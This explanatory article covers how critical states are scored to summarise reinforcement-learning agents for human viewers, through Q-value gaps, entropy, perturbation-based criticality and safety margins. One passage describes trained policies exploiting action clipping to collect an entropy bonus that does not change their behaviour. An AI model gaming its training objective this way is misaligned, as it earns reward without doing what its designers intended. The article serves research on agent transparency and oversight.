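# Critical states as summaries of an agent's behaviour: how they are chosen and what they show people

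## Why show a person only a few of an agent's states

A critical state is a situation in which an agent's choice of action makes a large difference to what happens afterwards. The agent may be a robot, a self-driving car, a program that plays a video game, or anything else that acts step by step and whose behaviour somebody has to judge. Nobody has time to watch everything an agent does, so researchers often pick out a handful of critical states and show a person what the agent does in each. The result is a policy summary, a small set of states or short clips that represents the agent's full behaviour. Policy summaries belong to explainable reinforcement learning, which tries to make agents that learn by trial and error understandable to people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists summarising as one of four ways to explain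 an agent's behaviour as a whole. The others are building the agent out of readable rules, redescribing its task in terms people use, and providing visual tools for inspecting it.

A summary serves a different purpose from an explanation of one decision. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) illustrates this with a program that recommends medical treatment. An explanation gives the reasons, after the fact, for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient. A summary shows the treatments the program would assign to several patients with different conditions, and a clinician can look at it before deciding whether to use the program.

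The practical reason for showing people a few of an agent's states is to help them decide how far to rely on it. A passenger has to choose whether to ride in a driverless car, and an engineer supervising robot arms has to know when to take over from them. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) adds choosing between several agents that could do the same job and deciding how much autonomy to grant one of them.

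None of these people can check everything the agent might do. Even the arcade game Pac-Man has too many states for that. Its maze has 1,293 distinct locations (Torrey and Taylor, 2013, *Teaching on a Budget*), and a full description of one moment covers the player, four ghosts and every remaining pellet. The five moving figures alone can be arranged in roughly a million billion ways. Road traffic has even more possible situations, including some that an experienced driver may never have considered, such as a tyre exploding on the car alongside. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, says that engineers can list every situation in a tightly structured place such as a factory, but not on a road or in a hotel lobby. A passenger might need to ride in a car for hours or days to get a feel for what it can handle, depending on what happens on the road, and would be relying all that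 time on a car that he or she understands poorly.

The usual alternative is an average, such as the number of miles a car has driven without an accident, but a viewer cannot learn from an average where the agent fails. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 of the company's cars because they could slow or stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and then drive past it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car set off again while a student was crossing the street.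 Most of the incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said it had installed a software fix. The safety record is real, but a parent at a bus stop could not have learned about this failing from it.

Footage of a few well-chosen moments would help that parent. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) illustrates which moments to choose with a car on a highway. When no other vehicles are nearby, the car can hold its speed, speed up or slow down a little, or edge left or right, and the journey turns out much the same. But when the vehicle directly in front brakes hard, the car must slow at once. An hour of film from the empty road shows a car staying on the road, which a good driving program and a poor one would both manage, while a few seconds behind the braking vehicle can tell them apart. A choice can also matter when there is no physical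 danger. In Amir and Amir's example, it hardly matters which of two city turnings a car takes if both lead to the same arrival time, but missing a highway exit can mean a long detour.

### How an agent values its actions

To find such moments automatically, researchers need a number for how much is at stake in each one, which they can calculate from the quantities used in reinforcement learning. A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. For the simulated highway car that Huang and colleagues trained, it consists of the car's lane, position and heading, and the relative positions, headings and speeds of the cars around it. An action is something the agent can do next, in this case change the steering angle. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that the designers use to express what they want. The highway car earns reward for moving forward and loses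 it for coming close to other cars, drifting off the centre of its lane or steering sharply. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of passing from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each possible action. It is often a neural network, and nobody can tell what the rule is just by looking at the network.

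An agent is trained to maximise its total reward over time rather than its immediate reward. The total usually includes a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If the rewards from now on are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the discounted total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

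Suppose the car on the highway gets a reward of 1 for each step of normal driving, a crash gives −100 and ends the trip, and γ is 0.9. Driving normally for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. On the empty road, holding speed has a Q-value of 10, and easing off slightly, which reduces the reward by 0.1 for one step, has a Q-value of 9.9. Behind the braking vehicle, slowing down might give no reward for one step and then return the car to normal driving, for a Q-value of 9, while holding speed causes a crash and has a Q-value of −100. The Q-values differ by 0.1 on the empty road and by 109 behind the braking vehicle, and the scores used to pick out critical states all measure this spread in some form.

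The discount factor γ also affects which states stand out. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 100 and comes twenty steps after a bad lane change. With γ at 0.9, the crash lowers the Q-value of the lane change by only about 12. With γ at 0.999, the value used for Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man agents, the reduction would be about 98. So whether a mistake with slow consequences stands out can depend on a setting that the designers chose for training.

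Huang and colleagues define the Q-value by assuming the agent takes the best available action at every later step, while Saulières and most others assume it follows its own policy. The two definitions agree for a policy that always takes its highest-valued action and differ for one that often takes worse actions.

An agent has to learn estimates of its Q-values, because nobody knows the true values outside small textbook problems. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent adjusts its estimate for an action after each step, moving it towards the reward it has just received plus γ times the highest estimated Q-value in the state it reaches. It can store these estimates in a table if the environment is small, but in a large one it computes them with a formula or a neural network. The Pac-Man agents that Amir and Amir summarised, for example, compute each Q-value from seven features, mostly distances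 to things in the maze, with a learned weight for each feature.

Both 2018 papers on critical states use these learned estimates. The method therefore needs only the outputs of the agent's networks, without an outside expert to mark the important moments or an understanding of what goes on inside the networks. However, errors in the agent's estimates affect which states people see.

The states come from rollouts, which are runs of the policy in its environment or, more often, in a simulator. The state and action are recorded at every step. A state that never occurs in a rollout cannot appear in a summary made this way, however important it is.

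### What a viewer can take in

A summary is meant to improve the viewer's mental model of the agent, which is their understanding of what the agent is trying to do, what it will do and what it can handle. Amir and colleagues (2019) cite earlier research on how people understand software, which found that users' mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that users struggle to make predictions with them. People also represent the world differently from machines. A driver may be thinking that a van driver seems impatient, while the car's policy is using a list of distances and speeds.

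A better mental model should lead to appropriate trust, which means relying on the agent where it acts well and not where it acts badly. Huang gives the example of a safety driver, who sits in an autonomous car in order to intervene. The driver might wrongly expect the car to handle a dangerous situation and leave the controls alone, or might be alarmed by an odd but safe manoeuvre and take the wheel unnecessarily. A summary that made people trust every agent more would therefore be a failure, even if they liked it.

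Summaries are also kept short because people given a long recording may stop early or lose focus and miss the part that matters. Amir and Amir limit a summary to a budget of k clips, and in their experiments k was five. Huang and colleagues showed ten states for each driving policy. Both numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of steps in the rollouts.

A summary has room for only a few states, so it matters which ones are chosen. According to the 2019 article, a summary should widely cover the states that interest the viewer, be relevant to the viewer's purpose, and give some indication of how likely each state is to come up. Amir and Amir had listed similar considerations the year before, including how varied the states are and how often the agent meets them, but they built their basic method on a different one, the effect of taking another action. A summary made this way could consist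 of five narrow escapes, which would show how the agent behaves in danger but not whether it is in danger every minute or once a year.

Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouts prepare. They note that scouting videos tend to show a player's successes, whereas a summary of an agent should show what it does in the chosen situations, whether or not that goes well.

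### From advising programs to informing people

The score behind these summaries began as a way for one learning program to get help from another. Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts, introduced the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state as an approximation of a learner's confidence. If the Q-values were close together, the learner had no clear preference among its actions and should ask a teacher for advice.

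In 2013, Torrey and Taylor applied the measure to the teacher instead, so that the teacher decides when to give advice. The teacher is an agent that has already mastered the task. It may give advice only a fixed number of times, partly because the eventual students might be people with limited patience, so it should save its advice for the states where the choice of move matters most. It finds these states from its own Q-values, which lie far apart when a single move can win or lose the game and close together when any move will do. In a typical Pac-Man game, the gap between its Q-values stayed small for long periods and rose sharply in peaks.

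Clouse used a small difference between the learner's Q-values as the signal for advice, while Torrey and Taylor used a large difference between the teacher's. The two uses are compatible because a beginner's Q-values may be similar only because it has not yet learned which action is better. Once an agent has finished learning, similar Q-values mean that the actions are about equally good. Torrey and Taylor give this reason for using the teacher's fully learned values.

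*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two approaches in Pac-Man. Under the most effective rule, the teacher stepped in when its own score was high and the student was about to take a different action from the one the teacher would have taken. After 200 training games, these students averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 under the next best rule. Two other rules relied on the student's half-learned values. Under one, the student asked for help when the difference was large, and under the other when it was small. The results did not differ significantly, so an unfinished learner's score was a poor guide to where help would do most good. This matters for summaries because an agent that people need to check has often not learned its task properly.

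The 2016 paper also considered how much effort it takes a human teacher to watch the student all the time, a problem earlier papers had set aside. Its first author, Ofra Amir, went on to write *HIGHLIGHTS* with Dan Amir. The method in *HIGHLIGHTS* uses the score from the advising work, which the paper credits. The advising work used the score to give a student a limited amount of advice in the important states, and *HIGHLIGHTS* uses it to show a human viewer a limited number of clips of them.

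Huang and colleagues published their robot paper a few months later in 2018 and seem to have reached the same idea by a different route. They cite neither Clouse nor Torrey and Taylor. They started from trust between people and robots, and their score compares the best action with the average one instead of the worst.

Both papers claim that a few states carry the essence of a policy, so a person who has seen what the agent does in them knows most of what they need to know about it. Huang and colleagues claim this only for most tasks, and some tasks have no such states. In *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Torrey and Taylor (2012) found that selective advice in a simple maze produced no faster learning than advice given without regard to the state, which they attributed to the maze having no critical decision points. An agent that crosses such a maze badly does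 so through many small errors, so no single clip would show that it performs badly.

The claim also depends on the agent's own estimate of which states matter. Amir and Amir write that a good summary should show the agent in states that the person considers important, but they measure importance by the agent's Q-values. The agent's ranking will match the person's only if the agent has learned the task well enough. A self-driving car that has not learned that red lights matter will give nearly the same Q-value to stopping and to driving on, so the score will rank a red light about as low as an empty highway.

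## Scoring a state by the gap between its actions

Among states where an agent has learned that its choice of action matters, the ranking depends on how a researcher combines each state's Q-values into one number, and researchers have not agreed on a method. Saulières found eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states, and they define a critical state in different ways. Later work repeatedly uses three scores from the two 2018 papers, either as the method or as a baseline.

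Amir and Amir use the best-to-worst gap from the advising work. For a state s and the actions a available in it, the score is

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

This is what the agent expects to lose if it takes the worst available action once and then returns to its policy. Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average one instead. If there are |A| actions to choose from, they call a state critical when

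maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold that the researcher sets. The best-to-average gap is what the agent expects to lose by picking one action blindly, with every action equally likely.

Huang and colleagues also propose a score that needs no Q-values, only the probability π(a|s) that the policy gives to each action. A state is critical under this score when the entropy of those probabilities is low:

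H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions in a state. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action there and reaches its maximum, log |A|, if the policy takes all |A| actions equally often. With four actions and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.39 nats. The threshold t for entropy is a different number from the one for the gap.

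The entropy score is useful when Q-values are missing, as in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), which uses entropy to choose which moments to show. The paper calls the score negative entropy, but its formula is for ordinary entropy, which is high where the policy is undecided. Choosing the states that score highest on that formula would therefore select the least critical ones by Huang and colleagues' definition.

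### Three states scored by hand

Suppose a car has four possible actions. In state A there is a barrier on the right, so turning right is worth 0 and the other three actions are worth 10 each. In state B the car ahead has braked, so slowing down is worth 10 and the other actions are worth 2 each. In state C the road is empty, and the best action is worth 10 while the others are worth 9 each.

The entropy score also needs a policy. A common choice is the softmax policy, which takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α is the temperature. At a low temperature the policy nearly always takes the best action, and at a high one it spreads its choices evenly. The table uses a temperature of 1.

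| State | Q-values | Best-to-worst gap | Best-to-average gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| B | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.01 |
| C | 10, 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.27 |

All three scores put the empty road (C) last, but they rank the other two differently. The best-to-worst gap puts A first, because hitting the barrier is 10 worse than the best action, while the worst mistake behind the braking vehicle is 8 worse. The best-to-average gap and entropy both put B well ahead. The entropy of A is close to that of C, since a policy that avoids the barrier still has three equally good actions.

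The best-to-worst gap is sensitive to a single disastrous action, while the best-to-average gap is more sensitive to a single good one. When n actions are equally good except for one that is worse by d, the best-to-average gap is only d/n. When the exception is better by d, the gap is d(n − 1)/n. The best-to-worst gap is d in both cases. The best-to-average gap is therefore n − 1 times larger for a single good action than for a single bad one, which is 3 times larger with four actions and 199 times larger with 200.

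Both rankings are useful for different purposes. A passenger who wants to be sure that the car never steers into a barrier would want to see A. But a program that picked its actions at random would get through A three times out of four and B only once in four, so a clip of the car doing the right thing in B is much better evidence that it has learned to drive.

### Why the robot study rewarded randomness

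Low entropy helps identify critical states only if training encourages the policy to vary its actions in other states, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not do. A policy trained purely for reward will take the action worth 10 in state C every time, even though the others are nearly as good, so its entropy there will be zero, just as in state B. Huang and colleagues point out that every state can appear critical under such a policy.

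They trained their driving policies with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning instead. The policy maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(·|sₜ)))],

which is the usual discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness at every step. The temperature α sets how much the bonus is worth. The best policy under this objective is a softmax over Q-values that include the future bonuses, which is why the softmax is a natural choice for the example above.

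A policy that chooses actions at random gets the largest possible entropy bonus, 1.39 at a temperature of 1, but loses reward equal to the gap between the best action and the average. On the empty road the loss is 0.75, so the bonus outweighs it, but behind the braking vehicle the loss is 6. The trained policy therefore acts at random where little is at stake and purposefully where a lot is, and its entropy reflects how much the choice of action matters.

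These entropies depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy of state C falls to about 0.0015 nats while that of A stays at 1.10, so the empty road looks far more critical than the barrier. At 10, the three entropies are 1.32, 1.31 and 1.39, and hardly differ. The road is the same at both temperatures. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which describes the training method used in the robot study, notes that the temperature can be absorbed into the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as cutting the temperature to a tenth.

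Huang and colleagues tried both scores on the driving policies and found the gap more reliable than entropy. They explain that a policy may learn to exploit features of its environment, such as action clipping, to raise its entropy. Many policies for continuous control draw their actions from a bell curve, which has no limits, but steering commands are limited, so the simulator cuts any command beyond the limit back to the limit.

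Suppose the car accepts steering values from −1 to 1, and in some state the policy draws from a bell curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 2. About 98% of the draws exceed 1, and the simulator treats each of them as a full turn in the same direction. The car almost always does the same thing, yet the entropy of the bell curve is 2.1 nats. Moving the centre to 9 and doubling the standard deviation adds another 0.69 nats without changing the behaviour. The policy earns a bonus for randomness that doesn't affect the steering, and a researcher who scores this state by entropy will overlook the car's commitment to one action.

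In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk, drawing muscle commands from bell curves and clipping them to the permitted range. Of these commands, 89% ended up within 5% of a limit. The centre of the curve lay outside the permitted range in 82% of cases, so a wide spread was not the only cause. In a follow-up, they replaced clipping with a smooth squashing function and varied only the entropy bonus. The share of commands near a limit was 71% with entropy measured before squashing, 19% with entropy measured after squashing, and 30% with no entropy bonus. He and colleagues used a different training method from the robot study, and Soft Actor-Critic normally measures entropy after squashing, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it affected the 2018 cars.

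Q-values avoid the problem because they depend on the rewards that follow, and those depend on what the car actually does.

High entropy, rather than low, can mark a critical state. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each of 294 states from 70 questions, they sampled several alternative actions from the agent's own policy, let the agent finish after each one, and used the standard deviation of the final reward as the state's criticality. The choice of action made almost no difference to the reward at more than half of the states, while the standard deviation was above 0.4 at around 10%. The critical states had higher entropy than the others (p = 0.002).

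Part of the explanation is the definition. Shen and colleagues measure how much the outcome varies over the actions the agent might really take, while the 2018 scores count every action, including those the agent would never choose. If the Q-values in the table were final outcomes, the softmax policy would produce a standard deviation of about 0.04 in A, 0.25 in B and 0.50 in C, and the empty road would rank as the most critical state. Training is the other part. The search agents had not been rewarded for acting at random when nothing was at stake, so their high entropy mostly reflected doubt about which search to try. Either high or low entropy can mark a critical state, and a researcher has to know how the policy was trained before choosing which to look for.

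### What changes a gap and what does not

Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, and a useful score should not change just because they did. The two gaps pass this test for one important kind of bonus. In potential-based reward shaping, the designers pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, such as closeness to the goal, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′. Over a whole run the additions cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the next adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every action in a state therefore loses the same amount, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) sets out:

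Q_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

If Φ is 3 in state A, the Q-values become 7, 7, 7 and −3, and the gaps are still 10 and 2.5. The softmax policy is also unchanged. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves this for any policy that depends only on the differences between Q-values, including softmax and always taking the best action.

Without the cancellation, a bonus for reaching certain states changes the gaps, since some actions lead to those states and others do not. Even a constant bonus can change them. In the highway example from the previous section, the gap behind the braking vehicle was 109. Adding 1 point to every step raises the value of driving on for ever from 10 to 20. Slowing down is then worth 19 and crashing −99, so the gap grows to 118. It grows because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the extra points from later steps.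 On the empty road the gap stays at 0.1.

Multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies every gap by the same constant. A car trained on rewards in pence has gaps a hundred times as large as those of an identical car trained on rewards in pounds. The order of the states stays the same, so a list of the ten most critical is unaffected, but the size of a gap can't be interpreted without knowing the reward scale. Entropy scores are more sensitive to scale, because changing it can also reorder the states, as the temperature example showed.

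Adding absurd actions distorts the gap scores more. If the car has a fifth action, switching off the engine on the motorway, with a Q-value of −90 in all three states, the best-to-worst gap becomes 100 everywhere, so the barrier, the braking vehicle and the empty road are tied. The best-to-average gaps become 22, 24.8 and 20.6. They keep their order but are closer together, and the empty road scores more than B did before. The entropies barely change, because a softmax policy almost never takes the absurd action. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their score may not make sense in domains with many possible actions, where an agent would never consider the worst one, and suggest trying the variance of the Q-values instead.

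The best-to-average gap also depends on how designers define the actions. If they split "slow down" in state B into three settings that work equally well, the Q-values become 10, 10, 10, 2, 2 and 2, and the gap falls from 6 to 4 even though the danger is the same. The number of actions can also vary within a game, as in Pac-Man, where most positions allow only some of the four moves. If each bad direction is worth d less than the good one, the gap is d/2 in a corridor with one good and one bad direction, and 3d/4 at a junction with one good direction out of four.

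### Why a threshold does not carry over

A fixed threshold t is therefore meaningful only for the agent it was chosen for. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) used the best-to-worst gap with a threshold of 100 on a simulated taxi, which marked 22 of 206 states as critical. The taxi loses at least 21 points on an ordinary step, so a gap of 100 equals the penalty for fewer than five wasted steps. If the designers had written the same penalties in units ten times larger, a threshold of 100 would have required a gap of 1,000 in the original units.

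In their work on advice between programs, Torrey and Taylor observed that each teacher has its own range of gaps, so they tried ten thresholds spread across that range for every pair of teacher and student and kept the most effective. In Pac-Man the best thresholds ran from 20 to 250, although every agent played the same game for the same points. Some of that spread comes from the teachers' Q-values and some from which student the teacher was advising. One teacher did best with a threshold of 50 when its student was built the same way, 100 when the student used a different learning method, and 250 when the student used different features to describe the maze.

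Selecting a fixed share of the states avoids having to set a threshold that depends on the scale of the Q-values. Huang and colleagues define critical states with a threshold, but in the driving study they ran each policy for 10,000 steps and kept the 10% of states with the largest gaps. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, also use 10%. Their score is the reduction in the variance of the total reward that comes from fixing the action, which equals the variance of the Q-values across actions when every action is equally likely. The three example states score 18.75, 12 and 0.19, so the barrier ranks first, as it does under the best-to-worst gap. If all actions but one have the same value, the variance is the same whether the remaining action is better or worse by a given amount.

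With a fixed share, one state in ten counts as critical even in a task where no choice matters much, or for an agent that has learned nothing. Two agents will also have the same number of critical states, so a viewer cannot tell from that number which agent faces more danger.

### Steering wheels and robot arms

Computing either gap requires a finite list of actions, but in the driving study the steering action can be any number between −1 and 1. Huang and colleagues therefore divided this range into 200 evenly spaced values and computed the Q-value of each. For an agent that has learned only the value of each state, not of each action, they suggest simulating every action for one step and using the value of the state it leads to.

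With so many actions, the best-to-average gap roughly compares the best action with the average over the whole steering range, so it depends on how wide a range the designers allow. Suppose that in some state, steering above 0.5 causes a crash with a reward of −100, and any other steering gives 0. A quarter of the range leads to the crash, so the gap is 25. If the designers limit steering to between −0.5 and 0.5, the gap in the same state is 0. The best-to-worst gap is 100 as long as one of the 200 values lies in the crash zone, even if the car would never steer that way.

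Dividing the range into separate values also becomes impractical when an action has many parts. If a robot arm takes seven numbers at each step and each is divided into 200 values, there are 200⁷ combinations, or about 13 quadrillion, so researchers score a random sample of actions instead.

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares the best-to-average gap and the variance score with a new score of its own, using robot arms that learn by copying demonstrations. In one task, the robot has to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The delicate moment comes just before contact, when the robot lines up its gripper over the handle, because a small error there leads to a bad grip and a dropped hammer. The best-to-average gap and the variance score both missed this moment and peaked later, while the robot was in contact with objects. Ciftci and colleagues attribute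 this to averaging over arbitrary actions, which include ones like flinging the arm sideways. A robot that has learned the task reasonably well does not do that, but it often misses by a few millimetres.

Their score counts only small errors. If a* is the action in the demonstration and ε is the largest error allowed, then

C(s) = max over errors |δ| ≤ ε of [Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a* + δ)].

This score is the gap between the best and worst actions near a sensible one, so an absurd action cannot inflate it. To estimate the gap, a second network is trained to find the small disturbances most likely to make the robot fail.

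They then trained new robots that practised the high-scoring states more often, and ran each 100 times on four simulated tasks. Robots that practised all states equally succeeded 48.5% of the time on average. Weighting by the best-to-average gap gave 46.0%, weighting by variance 49.2%, and weighting by small errors 61.5%. When the robots learned from only a quarter of the states, the differences were smaller, with success rates of 47.0% for a random quarter, 48.5% for the best-to-average gap and 54.0% for small errors. These results concern which states a robot should practise, not which ones a person should watch. A viewer may well want to see what the arm does where a large mistake is possible.

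The new score also adds a setting to choose, ε. If ε is too large, every state looks critical, and if it is too small, none does. In the cube-stacking task, random errors of up to 0.005 on a scale from −1 to 1 cut the original robot's success rate from 72% to 24%, and errors of up to 0.02 cut it to zero.

### Weighting the gap by preference or progress

State A shows what is odd about the best-to-worst gap. It gets the top score although three of its four actions are equally good. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, make this objection and respond by multiplying the gap by a weight:

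I(s, a) = [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)] × R(s, a).

They tried five weights, one at a time. The first is how decided the policy is, 1 − H/log |A|, which runs from 0 for a policy that chooses at random to 1 for one that always takes the same action. In the three example states this weight is 0.21, 0.99 and 0.09, so the weighted scores are 2.1, 7.9 and 0.09, and the braking vehicle moves ahead of the barrier. The second is how far the chosen action is above the average one, in standard deviations. The third is the Bellman error, the difference between an action's Q-value and the sum of the reward that followed and the discounted value of the next step. The last two use V(s), the value of the state, as a sign of progress to the goal. One is the position of V(s) between the lowest and highest known values, and the other, which they call V-Goal, is |V(s)/V(s_final)|, where s_final is the final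 state.

They use the result to rank whole runs instead of single states, by averaging the weighted score over every step. To test this, they collected runs throughout the training of agents on two standard problems, so that they had both good and bad ones. In Acrobot, an agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height and loses a point per step. In LunarLander, it lands a spacecraft within 1,000 steps. For each weight, they computed the average reward and length of the five top-ranked runs.

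| Weight on the gap | Acrobot reward | LunarLander reward | LunarLander length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gap alone) | −69.0 | 116.87 | 1000.0 |
| Bellman error | −69.8 | 117.37 | 1000.0 |
| Place between lowest and highest value | −69.0 | 120.59 | 1000.0 |
| How decided the policy is | −72.2 | 121.27 | 871.0 |
| Chosen action against average | −69.0 | 188.12 | 433.2 |
| V-Goal | −67.8 | 207.13 | 319.2 |

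V-Goal performed best on both problems, by about one step in Acrobot and by a wide margin in LunarLander. The runs ranked highest by the gap alone all reached the 1,000-step limit without landing properly. Weighting by how decided the policy is, the natural remedy for state A, helped little in LunarLander and did worse than no weighting in Acrobot.

F and colleagues then checked the best run under V-Goal and the best run under the gap alone. At each state along the run, they made the agent take a different action from the one it had taken, then let it continue by its own policy. For the V-Goal run, every alternative took longer in Acrobot and earned less in LunarLander. For the best run under the gap alone, some alternatives were better than the original.

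That is good evidence that V-Goal finds good runs, but not that it finds critical states. Sorting the runs by total reward would, by definition, have done at least as well in the table without scoring any states. A viewer deciding whether to trust the spacecraft also needs to see it in trouble, but a state with a value near zero gets a weight near zero however wide its gap. Unlike the gap alone, the weighted score also depends on potential-based shaping, which changes V(s) by Φ(s), so a harmless bonus can reorder the states. In Acrobot, values are negative and an accurate V(s) is furthest from zero at the start, so the ratio shrinks as the arm approaches its target, whereas a measure of progress should grow.

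F and colleagues themselves report another limit. Ranking runs explains little when all of them come from a fully trained agent, because the runs are nearly equal in quality. For such agents, F and colleagues propose going back to single states and looking for the few critical ones within one good run.

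## Checking the score against the measured cost of wrong actions

A gap between Q-values predicts how much return a mistake would lose, and researchers can check the prediction by making the agent act wrongly and measuring the loss. The prediction assumes that the agent's Q-values are accurate and that the agent deviates once and then returns to its policy.

Learned values can be badly wrong. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on FrozenLake, a small navigation task, and picked out the experiences that most harmed its learning. For each one, they simulated many runs from the same state and action to estimate the action's true advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. In a considerable share of these cases, the agent's own estimate had the opposite sign, so a poor action was rated better than average or a good one worse. These were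 the worst cases from an agent still in training, so the result does not give an error rate for finished agents.

Assuming that the agent deviates only once also leaves out many realistic failures. In Pong, a video version of table tennis, moving the paddle the wrong way for one step does no harm while the ball is far away, because the agent has time to correct it, but sixteen wrong steps in a row may lose the point.

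### Replacing the agent's actions with random ones

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed measuring the loss directly, and gave the full method a year later in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They define the true criticality of time t as the reward the agent can expect to lose if it takes random actions for the next n steps:

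c(t, n; π) = E[R | π] − E[R | π′(t, n)].

Here R is the total discounted reward from time t onwards. The perturbed policy π′(t, n) follows the agent's policy π except at steps t to t + n − 1, where it chooses actions uniformly at random. The formula gives exactly the best-to-average gap when n = 1, the agent always takes its highest-valued action and its Q-values are correct. Larger values of n cover longer runs of random actions. The result is in the same units as the task's reward, so users can compare it with a loss they would accept.

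The measurement has four steps:

1. Run the agent in a simulator up to time t and save the simulator's state.
2. Let the agent continue by its own policy for h steps and add up the discounted reward.
3. Reload the saved state, force n random actions, return control to the policy until h steps have passed, and add up the reward again. Repeat this with fresh random actions.
4. Subtract the average total of the random runs from the total in step 2.

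Averaging over a sample is necessary because an agent with six actions could take about 2.8 trillion different sequences over sixteen steps. Grushin and colleagues ran at least ten trials for each measurement and stopped when they were 95% confident that the average was within 0.2 of the true value. Ending each trial after h steps leaves out about γʰ of the loss if rewards arrive steadily. With their γ of 0.99, keeping this below 1% took 459 steps. The method needs a simulator that can save and reload its state or replay a run identically from the start.

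They considered forcing the agent to take its worst action instead. But the agent's own network determines which action is worst, and if its values are faulty it may choose a harmless one, so the measurement would miss the danger. They also rejected the variance of the outcomes, which is related to the variance score in the previous section. Variance can rise while the average loss from a random action falls. Suppose the agent has 21 actions, and its choice is worth 100 while the other 20 are worth −100. The variance is about 1,814, and any departure from the policy loses 200. If the 21 actions are spread evenly from −100 to 100, the variance doubles to about 3,667, but a random action loses only 100 on average.

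True criticality is misleading when the policy itself chooses the wrong action. Suppose the highway car has four possible actions when the vehicle ahead brakes, and slowing down is worth 9 while each of the others is worth −100. A random action is worth −72.75 on average. For a car that slows down, true criticality is 9 + 72.75 = 81.75. For a car that has wrongly learned to hold its speed, it is −100 + 72.75 = −27.25, because a random action would do better on average. This car therefore gets a negative score at the moment when it most needs supervision. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Measuring against the best possible policy would solve it, but someone would first have to find that policy.

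### From a quick score to a safety margin

Measuring true criticality is also too slow to help a person supervising an agent live. Grushin and colleagues took about a week on one desktop computer to collect data for two agents playing Pong and two playing Beamrider, a game about shooting enemy ships. They therefore used the measurements to calibrate a proxy, a score that a computer can calculate instantly from what the agent is observing.

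For agents trained with APE-X, a form of Q-learning, their proxy was the gap between the best and worst actions' Q-values. Agents trained with A3C output action probabilities instead of Q-values, so the proxy for them was the difference between the largest and smallest log-probabilities. For a softmax policy over Q-values, that difference equals the best-to-worst gap divided by the temperature.

For each agent they ran 1,000 episodes, chose one moment in each, and recorded the proxy and the true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. Most moments have a very low proxy, so they chose half of the moments at random and the other half to spread the proxy values evenly. For each proxy value and number of random actions, they then estimated the loss that 95% of cases stay below.

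The safety margin is the largest number of random actions for which this 95% limit stays within a loss the user has chosen to tolerate. Suppose the proxy's current value is 5, the user accepts a loss of 1, and the limits for 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.7. The margin is then 4. A program can look up the margin in a table while the agent runs.

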